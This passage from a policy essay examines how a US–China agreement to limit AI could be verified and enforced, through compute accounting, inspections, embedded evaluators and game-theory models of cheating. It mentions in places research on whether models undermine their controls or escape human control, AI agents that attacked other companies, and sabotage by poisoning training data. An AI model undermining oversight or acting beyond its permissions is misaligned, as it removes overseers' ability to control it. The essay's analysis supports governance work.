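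Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for satellite detection, but a smaller one for chip counting. The same 100,000 chips would be missing from the count whether they were in one building or twenty, which is why Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of data centers. More sites would also mean more staff who could expose the project. A small project has little reason to split up, since satellites would already miss it. It could gain much more by using hardware that nobody counts. Baker and colleagues warn that if thousands of consumer devices could train a dangerous model together, checks on AI chips would fail.

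Better algorithms are the greatest long-term threat to this kind of verification. The MIRI draft assumes that the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years of progress the large project could match a current frontier model in 11 days, instead of more than nine months. The small project would still need nearly three years, but after five years of progress it would need only about four months.

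A commenter on *AI 2040* fears a more sudden advance, in which researchers discover an algorithm that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. He thinks this will probably happen. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that there have been few leaps in AI design that work with far less compute than frontier models. Even the transformer's sevenfold saving falls far short of the hundredfold saving that the small project would need to match the large one. But steady gains of threefold a year would add up to that in a little over four years, if the project could get hold of the new methods. An agreement meant to last longer would need research limits like those in the MIRI draft, or would have to rely on insiders to report secret projects.

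## Checking what declared data centers and laboratories do

A register of data centers would show inspectors where most chips are, but not what the chips are doing. At the speed assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 chips could train a model up to the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and serve customers for the rest of the year. Inspectors would have to find out whether it had done such training, and the owner would want them to do so without learning how its models work or what its customers, some perhaps military, use them for.

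Researchers have proposed checking the work at declared data centers and laboratories either with instruments that reveal as little as possible about it or by sending inspectors in to look at nearly everything. Instruments would protect secrets much better, but most of them don't exist yet. Inspectors could start soon if both governments let them in.

### Re-running a sample of the work

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. For a known data center, they want inspectors to confirm that the operator's account of its work is true and complete.

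Inspectors could test whether the account is true roughly as follows:

1. The operator records which programs the chips ran, on what data and with what results. For a training run, the results include regular copies of the model's parameters.
2. The operator puts each record through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives inspectors the string. They can't reconstruct the record from it, but the string will no longer match if the operator changes the record later.
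3. Inspectors choose some of the records at random. The operator has already handed over the strings, so it can't rewrite the records they choose.
4. A trusted cluster, meaning a small group of chips that both countries have examined and guard together, repeats the chosen work. It tells inspectors only whether the results match and whether the work was allowed.

A fairly small sample could be enough. Suppose each record covers one hour of work on a server with eight chips. The seven-hour run would make up about 0.08 percent of the site's records for the year, so inspectors would have to check about 3,800 records for a 95 percent chance of finding part of it. A trusted cluster of 100 chips could check that many in 13 days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of the training runs for today's frontier models, would take up 79 percent of the year, so inspectors would need to check only two records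 for the same chance of finding it.

This calculation assumes that a false record always fails the test. In practice, two machines can get slightly different answers from the same program, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order. Inspectors would have to accept these small differences without also accepting false records. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to pass a partial check is an unsolved problem.

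An operator could also leave a secret run out of its records. To catch this, inspectors could estimate the site's total computing from its electricity use and compare it with the declared work. If the estimate could be wrong by 5 percent, the site could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Over a year, those chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 60 times the MIRI limit but only 6 percent of a current frontier run. Electricity readings alone would therefore work much better for checking a high cap than a low one.

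### Devices on and around the chips

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that depend on people. They think each could verify an agreement alone if governments built it fully, so anyone cheating would have to get past several at once.

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Record the chip's work for confidential analysis | Each side must trust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
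| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Measure power use and similar signals, to compare with re-run samples | Governments would probably need separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Encourage staff to report violations | A cheat may rely on a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
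| National intelligence | Spy on the other side | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

Features built into chips could give the most exact results, but the United States and China would find them hard to trust. Beijing would have to believe that a monitoring feature in an Nvidia chip did nothing else, and Washington would have to believe the same about Huawei's chips. Replacing chips would also be expensive. Two million H100s, roughly equal to China's total computing power, would cost about $60 billion at 2025 prices.

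Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because they sit outside the chip. Engineers from both countries could examine each device before anyone installed it, and could add some versions to existing chips. They would also have to protect the equipment afterward. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to let inspectors tell whether somebody has opened it. Baker and colleagues say that engineers still have to design and make tamper-proof enclosures for servers.

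Governments could also limit the connections between chips. Chips could keep fast links within small groups, which are enough to run a model, but have slow links between groups, which would slow training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, would require groups of chips to repeatedly exchange updates of about 200 gigabytes. Over a link that carries one gigabyte per second, each exchange would take more than three minutes, and half a million exchanges would take over three years. The same link would be fast enough to send answers to customers, since even a long answer is only a few kilobytes.

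AI Frontiers suggests a rule of this kind, under which some data centers could run models but not pre-train them. Inspectors could check compliance by looking at the cables and switches, which would be easier than checking the contents of every job. The rule would do much less to stop automated AI R&D than to stop pre-training, since copies of a model can do research without exchanging much data. Training methods that need fewer data exchanges would also weaken it.

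### How close the tools are to working

The technical tools aren't ready to support a treaty. Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and found plausible ways to address every problem they identified. But they expect a state could get around the devices on and near chips until researchers make substantial progress. Many of these devices haven't been built, let alone tested by experts trying to defeat them. The layers that depend on people need little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picked its accomplices carefully.

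*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left two large tasks for later researchers: developing hardware that resists tampering and protects privacy, and organizing exercises in which experts try to evade the checks. A year later, Baker and colleagues were still asking for both, along with funding and pilot programs, which they suggested companies could volunteer for.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a US government project to speed this up. Nvidia would help through a defense contract, and the project might work with the British program Safeguarded AI. It would aim to preserve the option of delaying very advanced AI, even while the government was building it. An advocate of a democratic lead could support such a project, because it would commit the United States only to finding out whether the tools work.

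Even a perfect tool could show only technical facts, such as whether a developer used more than a certain number of FLOP. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, governments would still need to work out whether staying below that number made anyone safer.

### Putting inspectors inside the companies

Whole-lab inspection, a proposal published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, is meant to avoid the wait by giving American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to each other's AI companies and read-only access to their records. The records would include messages between employees, work logs, code, and data on what the chips were doing. Inspectors could also question staff and examine the hardware.

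According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and save the logs of their experiments. A company could give inspectors access to these systems without building new ones, and AI agents could help the inspectors search the records for possible violations.

Inspectors with this much access could check rules that a compute cap doesn't cover. To limit automated AI R&D, they could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether any are research on making models more capable. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision and how much compute a company uses to run its own models. They could also make sure no AI system starts a training run by itself.

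Rules on post-training would involve more judgment. Inspectors would test how much a model had improved and check which skills its training data was meant to teach. A company might be allowed to train a model to resist misuse or help with medicine, but not to make it much better in general. According to AI Frontiers, these checks could support a slowdown for many years while researchers built better tools.

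The claim that these checks need no new technology is convincing for simple rules at a company that has let inspectors in. An inspector who can see every large job on a cluster can notice an unauthorized one without a special chip. The claim is less convincing for rules about the purpose of research or how fast AI may improve. Two experts can read the same experiment log and disagree about whether the work makes a model safer or more capable. More access wouldn't settle that, and rival governments would have reasons to disagree.

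Inspectors would also depend on the company's records. A determined state might tamper with those records or with the monitoring systems, so inspectors would have to compare what they read with what they saw and heard on site. The AI agents helping them would be another weak point. AI Frontiers suggests using the company's own agents or trusted outside ones, but an American inspector could hardly rely on a Chinese company's model to report that company's violations.

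### What METR has seen at Anthropic

American companies began a milder version of this in the fall of 2026. In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside researchers, called embedded evaluators, "ongoing, employee-like access". He called this the key step for verifying any promise to pace AI. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

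METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can make it remove information in narrow categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Both companies had wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other reviewers at Anthropic still have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs permission to publish.

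The first major result came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that the pace of AI R&D had doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and thinks AI's help with research probably explains most of the increase. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the true multiple could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

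The acceleration was larger than METR's team had expected. From Anthropic's public models alone, one could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. That argument failed only when METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. This is the best evidence so far that insiders can find things that matter to an agreement and that outsiders would miss.

However, the width of the estimate shows how hard it would be to enforce a limit on the rate of AI progress. If an agreement had let AI improve at no more than one and a half times the old rate, METR couldn't have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying, even with employee-like access and the company's cooperation. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too. A ban on a particular act, such as letting AI agents launch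 training runs, would be much easier to check than a limit on a rate.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The METR team had seen this material, so it could still reach a conclusion, but the redactions make that conclusion hard for anyone else to check. The redacted parts include METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which a government would need to decide how urgently to act.

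### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI signed up four assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can see some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their jobs are fairly specific:

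- Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will spend four months on whether models try to undermine the controls on them, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test the systems that monitor its models.
- A team from Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
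- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Several safety researchers said this fell well short of what Altman had promised. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

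OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Under another condition, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening but thinks the one by Goodfire looks much like contract work.

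An arms inspector couldn't work under such terms, because a government that was breaking an agreement would leave the people who knew about it off the approved list. OpenAI has some reason to help its assessors, since it invited them to find faults it may not know about. A treaty inspector, however, has to assume that the host may be hiding something.

### Too few people and too little authority

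Six METR researchers are very few for Anthropic, which has about 5,500 staff by the LinkedIn count used for the employees' letter. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team this small will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He says it will find real problems in the areas it reaches but leave the rest unreviewed. He also notes that the largest banks, which Anthropic gives as its model, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with them.

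An earlier investigation had the same difficulty. After OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. Inspecting a whole lab also relies on AI agents for analysis. Better models would help. Governments could afford hundreds of inspectors, but they would have to find that many people who understood frontier AI and could pass security checks in both countries.

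Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also questions METR's independence, since it has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. A treaty would address most of these problems, because inspectors would answer to a rival government and a company couldn't dismiss them. If the host government expelled them, the other side could treat that as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Amodei has since proposed writing embedded evaluators into American law, which would give them firmer standing in the United States.

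Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before there is much to verify. Companies rarely make precise claims about safety, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Inspectors would face this problem under an agreement that required AI to be "safe", but would mostly avoid it under one that limited compute or banned specific kinds of automated work.

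### Would either government let them in?

Anthropic won't show METR its models' architecture, even though METR is a friendly American nonprofit that has agreed to keep secrets. Whole-lab inspection would let Chinese officials read the code, which would reveal the architecture and much else. Every day, those officials would see roughly the material that Anthropic removed from METR's report because it might help competitors, and they would have strong reason to report it to Beijing.

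The Chinese government would also have objections, because American inspectors with access to a company's computing records would learn how many chips the company had and perhaps how it got them. If some were smuggled, the inspectors would be gathering evidence that could be used to enforce American export controls. Beijing might ask for an amnesty or an end to the controls before it let inspectors in.

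AI Frontiers answers that trade secrets leak anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on Slack. States can bribe or pressure insiders and break into networks. If a country tried to race ahead in secret, its rival would soon learn its methods, so on this view inspectors would learn little that spies couldn't.

This argument is partly right. If China already gets most American methods within months, inspections would give away less than they seem to. But a spy may get an incomplete or outdated copy, and companies can make theft harder by improving their security. Inspectors would get current information legally, with employees on hand to explain it. Also, if each government could see so easily into the other's laboratories, it would already have a good idea of whether the other was cheating and would need inspectors less.

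While both countries obeyed a cap, a better training method would bring less advantage because neither could use it in a larger model. It would be much more useful to a country planning to break the agreement, which could collect its rival's best ideas through inspections and then leave. Access to code is therefore most dangerous when one side could abandon the agreement quickly.

AI Frontiers compares its proposal to the way American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads. Those inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build better ones. Inspecting a whole lab is closer to the American demand to inspect any missile-related site, which Washington dropped to avoid opening its own sensitive factories to Soviet inspectors.

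The two governments could ask for less access. Inspectors might stay in the data centers, watch for large jobs, and use a trusted cluster to check samples, without reading employees' messages or the rest of the code. They would lose much of their ability to check rules on research. In return, each company would need to hide far less from them, and technical tools could take over more of the inspectors' work as the tools improved.

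### Research outside the inspected companies

Inspectors at the leading companies wouldn't see a military laboratory, a university or a new company that nobody had declared. AI Frontiers relies mainly on chip records and satellite images to find secret projects, and these can easily miss small sites. A government could leave a company open to inspectors and move a few of its best researchers somewhere else.

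The researchers would still need chips to test their ideas on a large scale. If they took the chips from a declared data center, inspectors might notice the missing compute. If well-known scientists stopped coming to work, someone would probably ask why. Whole-lab inspection covers only known companies, but it would make it harder to take people and hardware from them. It offers much less protection against a group that had never worked at those companies and could make progress with a few hundred chips.

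Inspectors could ask to visit any place they suspected. Each government would have to decide whether to open military sites that might have nothing to do with AI. If visits were voluntary, a government that was cheating would refuse them, but an honest one might also refuse, to protect other secrets. An agreement could instead cover only places with enough chips to matter, but negotiators would have to accept that small projects might escape inspection and set the limits with that in mind.

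## Whether cheating would pay

Inspections would not find every small project, so a government that signed an agreement would sometimes have a chance to cheat. Its decision would depend on what it could gain, how much it feared losing control of the AI it built, and what its rival would do if it found out. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a way of weighing these factors.

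### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think an agreement would collapse usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. If the AI race works like this, each country does better by racing, whether or not its rival holds back.

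Supporters of restraint tend to describe the choice between restraint and racing as a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter alone can catch only a rabbit. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, but fears catching nothing if the other goes after rabbits. In this model, a country doesn't want to cheat if it trusts the other to show restraint, and it races only if it expects the other to race.

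The same two countries can be in either game, depending on how dangerous they think AI is. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Mutual restraint is worth 6 to each country, winning the race 10, losing it 0, and a catastrophe −20 to both. If p is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, and a country that races alone otherwise wins, it can expect

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

This is more than 6 only if p is below about 13 percent. If both race, we assume that each has an even chance of winning and that the risk stays the same. The table shows what one country can expect at two levels of risk.

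| Chance of catastrophe | Its choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 6 | −1 |
| 5% | Race | 8.5 | 3.75 |
| 20% | Hold back | 6 | −4 |
| 20% | Race | 4 | 0 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, each does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is then stable if the two trust each other. Mutual racing is stable too, because a country that stopped alone would fall from 0 to −4. Even a much higher risk wouldn't change that, since stopping alone leaves the other country's dangerous project running. It would change only if a second racer added a lot of danger, in this example by raising the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to more than 36 percent.

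A country doesn't need to trust the other completely to hold back. If the risk is 20 percent, it should hold back when it is at least 67 percent sure that the other will too. If the risk is 40 percent, it needs to be only 27 percent sure.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar model. The game changes at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1 percent risk if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that leaders might value winning far more than this, for instance if they hoped AI would let them live almost forever.

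In both the post and the example above, the point at which a stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. Advocates of a democratic lead put most of their effort into describing how bad a Chinese victory would be, but this alone can't change which game is being played. A worse loss does make trust harder. If losing were worth −10 instead of 0, a country facing a 20 percent risk would need to be 80 percent sure that its rival would show restraint.

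### What the published models assume

An early and influential model, in *Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), doesn't include an agreement at all. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the less safety it kept, the likelier a disaster. If no team knows how capable any of them is, the chance of disaster is

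1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ is how much capability matters compared with taking risks. (If μ is larger than e × n, the chance is zero.) Take μ as 1. Two teams that would as soon see a disaster as see the other win have a 50 percent chance of causing one, and five such teams have an 80 percent chance. If two teams dislike each other half as much, the chance falls to zero.

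Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. For the two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each knows both teams' exact capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, found that this knowledge can either raise or lower the danger, since teams that learn they are far apart compete less. Inspectors would give each country this kind of information. It would be useful while both kept the agreement, but if it failed, two countries that knew they were nearly level might race harder than before.

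Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing from the same assumptions used to argue for it. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational, understand this, and care most about survival. A rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Any AI able to defeat the great powers would also be disastrous if it escaped control, and even if it didn't, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

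Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs of 10 for each country if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, 2 for a country that races alone and 0 for one that holds back alone. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that the other will. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a lone victory is worth only a fifth as much as restraint. Amodei, who thinks careful developers can build powerful AI safely, would choose very different numbers. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational government would race because it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise. Their argument barely covers a country that cheats for something smaller, such as better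 cyberattacks, without approaching superintelligence.

Cheating is also less attractive if it does little to improve a country's chances. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, find that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

where A is the value of arriving first, B the value of arriving second, and c the shared cost of the added danger. A country that goes slowly against a fast rival has a chance x of arriving first anyway. If being first is worth 10 more than being second, racing is worth 4 when x is 10 percent but only 1 when x is 40 percent. A secret project might therefore be too small to be worth the risk.

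An AI lead may be worth less than its advocates suppose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites one scholar who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon erase any advantage. The paper adds that leaders who wrongly feared a first strike might still act on that fear in a crisis.

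Most of these models treat the two countries as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of them a lead. In that case, only the country behind wants to race. The leader would probably win anyway, so it has little reason to add danger, while its rival sees a chance to overtake it.

Their formulas show how much more willing to race the country behind can be. Suppose racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, the loser gets nothing, and the leader would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice. With the level of technological uncertainty in their main example, the leader holds back once it thinks catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good, while the country behind holds back only once it thinks catastrophe is about 3.7 times that bad. This supports the American worry that China, as the country behind, would be more likely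 to cheat. But the result comes from a preprint whose model lets each country choose only once, and two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

### How likely detection has to be

If a country would gain by cheating, it might still hold back for fear of discovery. Let G be what it gains if nobody finds out and L what it loses if somebody does, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of detection is d, it can expect to gain

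(1 − d)G − dL

Cheating doesn't pay when this is below zero, which means when

d > G ÷ (G + L)

If a country would gain 9 by cheating undetected and lose 1 if caught, inspectors would need more than a 90 percent chance of catching it to make cheating a bad bet. If the gain and the loss were equal, they would need more than a 50 percent chance. Governments can therefore make up for weak inspections by punishing cheating more heavily, or by choosing limits that countries would gain less by breaking.

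If discovery leads both countries to race on equal terms, the earlier example gives values for G and L. With no risk of catastrophe, a country that cheats gains 4 if undetected and loses 1 if caught, so detection has to be at least 80 percent likely to deter cheating. The required chance of detection falls to 53 percent when the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, and to 22 percent when the risk is 10 percent. Above a 13 percent risk, a country wouldn't cheat even if it were sure of getting away with it. A government that takes the danger seriously is much easier to deter than one that doesn't, so leaders' beliefs may matter as much as the quality of the inspections.

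The formula leaves out two practical problems. A government deciding whether to cheat acts on its own estimate of d, and leaders who trust their secret services too much may cheat even when inspectors would probably catch them. Inspectors can also raise false alarms. A system that reported every suspicious building would catch more cheats but could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

### How quickly a cheat could get ahead

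Detection helps only if it comes early enough. Breakout time is how long a country would need, from the day it started cheating, to gain an advantage it could use. The other side has to notice, confirm the evidence, decide what to do and get its own work going again. An agreement is fairly safe if

detection time + response time < breakout time

The hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents from the earlier calculations would need about nine and a half months for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If inspectors found it after four months, the other government took two months to confirm the evidence and decide what to do, and its companies needed two more to restart, the companies would be back at work about six weeks before the secret run ended. If better algorithms cut the compute required by two-thirds, the run would take little more than three months and finish before inspectors found anything.

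A shorter breakout also gives inspectors less time to find the project. If they had a 20 percent chance of finding it each month, they would have a 91 percent chance over eleven months but only 49 percent over three. Eleven months would be just enough to deter the country with 9 to gain and 1 to lose. Three months wouldn't quite deter a country with as much to lose as to gain.

But the honest side wouldn't have to finish first. A country with two million registered chips could in principle complete the same run in about two weeks, if all of them could work together. Leaving declared data centers intact would therefore give each country a way to catch up if the other cheated. It would also let either one break out openly, by expelling the inspectors and training on its declared chips. The other would know immediately, but that wouldn't help much if it had far fewer chips. China would have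 more reason than the United States to fear such a breakout.

Automated AI R&D would make a small head start more valuable. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a country with a three-month head start gets about a third more out of the same compute. If progress is twice as fast, which is roughly the speed-up METR found in AI R&D at Anthropic, it gets about 1.7 times as much. At the pace Aschenbrenner expected, with a decade of progress in a year, it gets nearly 16 times as much. He bases his claim that an agreement would be unstable on this advantage, and the argument is good if research can speed up that much. Scher and colleagues, who want an agreement, also think a feedback loop in AI R&D could produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years.

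Katzke and Futerman reply that a leap that fast is also the hardest to control, because researchers would have very little time to adapt their safety methods. If progress were slower, rivals would have time to match it or interfere. Cheating would therefore be most dangerous to the cheating government when it promised the most advantage.

### Whether a long pause makes breakout easier

Even if neither country cheats, a long pause can leave both closer to a breakout. Better chips and algorithms would shorten a secret run, and some of that progress would probably continue in permitted work even under research limits like those in the MIRI draft.

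Progress in safety could also weaken an agreement. Suppose researchers used a pause to cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 percent. In the example, racing alone would then be worth 7, more than the 6 from restraint. Two countries that had needed only to trust each other would now also need inspections good enough to deter cheating. Roussel and colleagues expect something similar if countries can revisit their choices over time. They think a country has reason to pause until it gains less from further safety work than from getting ahead of its opponent.

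By the time the temptation to cheat returned, AI would be safer and inspectors would have had years to improve their tools, so a longer pause isn't necessarily less stable. But negotiators would have to expect breakout times to shrink, and tighten inspections as that happened. They could also agree in advance how both countries would restart, so that neither had to worry about being second.

### What the other side could do

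The simplest response to cheating is to resume development. This threat is believable because a country that discovers its rival racing would usually want to race anyway. In models where countries choose repeatedly, one version of this response is the "grim trigger", under which a single violation ends cooperation for good. Abraham and colleagues find that the grim trigger can sustain an agreement if both countries expect enough benefit from continued cooperation.

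That expectation gets weaker as powerful AI gets closer. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that somebody builds it, the two countries can expect nine more years of cooperation first. If the chance is 50 percent, they can expect one. So the threat to end cooperation is weakest when a breakout would matter most. A grim trigger is also far too severe for a minor violation, and a government that doesn't want to restart the race may ignore the evidence. An agreement could instead let the other side match the violation, for instance by training one model of the same size.

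Sanctions, which Scher and colleagues include along with visa bans, would increase the penalty for cheating. But governments would need time to agree on them, and the sanctions would do little damage in the few months a breakout might take. In the case where a country could gain 9 if it succeeded and lose 1 if it was caught, sanctions that tripled the loss would lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating only from 90 percent to 75 percent.

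Cutting off chips would be a more direct penalty. It would stop a country that cheated from expanding its project or replacing broken hardware, though the project could keep using the chips it had. This threat works best against a country that is still receiving chips. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to cut off.

### Threatening sabotage

A harsher response to cheating is to stop the project by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country aggressively sought to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would deter any country from trying.

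In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney writes that the sabotage could range from cyberattacks on data centers to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. AI Frontiers describes sabotage as a fallback if either country refuses or expels inspectors. It suggests that attackers could secretly poison a model's training data, or damage chips as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges.

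MAIM doesn't depend on goodwill, and it would exploit some of the features that make AI hard to protect, such as huge data centers and fragile supply chains. It might also happen without anyone planning it, because a government that believed its rival was months away from permanent military superiority would certainly consider an attack.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as reliably as nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nobody has agreed which AI project would justify an attack, and that rivals may not see one coming. The victim of a cyberattack may also be unsure who was responsible. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether governments would recognize the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees with the proposal's description of the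 rivalry, but doubts that sabotage could hold back a determined country for long.

This last objection is particularly serious because sabotage under MAIM has to succeed before the other side finishes its AI, and if it fails, there may not be a second chance. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation, by contrast, can carry out its threat after an attack.

Sabotage could also start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably slow AI rather than stop it permanently, and that deterrence could become more dangerous as companies improve their defenses. If cyberattacks no longer worked, a government would have to threaten missile strikes. A country that feared such strikes might move its data centers underground or spread them out, which would also make inspections harder. An attack based on a false alarm would do far more harm than restarting training because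 of one, since a government could stop training again.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that major powers would probably threaten dangerous projects even if nobody recommended it. They argue that the right measures could make those threats a stable deterrent. This reasonably answers people who think the alternative to deterrence is a peaceful race, but it doesn't show that the measures would be easier to negotiate than limits on AI itself.

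An agreement could supply some of what MAIM lacks. A compute cap sets a clear limit for both countries, and inspectors give them better evidence of who has crossed it. Scher and colleagues keep the option of disrupting a superintelligence project if other pressure fails. But an agreement that gathered each country's chips into declared facilities would also give that country's rival a list of targets. A government that took the threat of sabotage seriously might hide some of its chips to protect them, even if it never meant to train a forbidden model.

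## What the two governments have said and agreed since 2023

Inspections and penalties are useful only if both governments want an agreement. Some critics of joint restraint expect Beijing to refuse serious talks, dismiss the danger of AI, or sign an agreement only to catch up. American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI at five meetings since 2023, and officials have also met without them. These talks are fairly good evidence that China will discuss AI, and weaker evidence that its leaders worry about it. The two governments have never agreed to limit AI development, so the talks aren't evidence of whether China would obey a limit.

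| Date | Who met | What they agreed about AI | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, near San Francisco | Their governments would discuss AI risks | Nothing |
| May 2024 | Officials, in Geneva | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | One military use |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Beijing | Their governments would hold a dialogue on AI | Nothing |
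| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Washington | A standing dialogue and an incident channel | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, on the American account | Some military uses |

### Biden and Xi, 2023 and 2024

Officials took six months to arrange the AI talks that Biden and Xi promised in November 2023. The officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects or rules. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Geneva as more of a "setting up the table" meeting. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls on AI chips.

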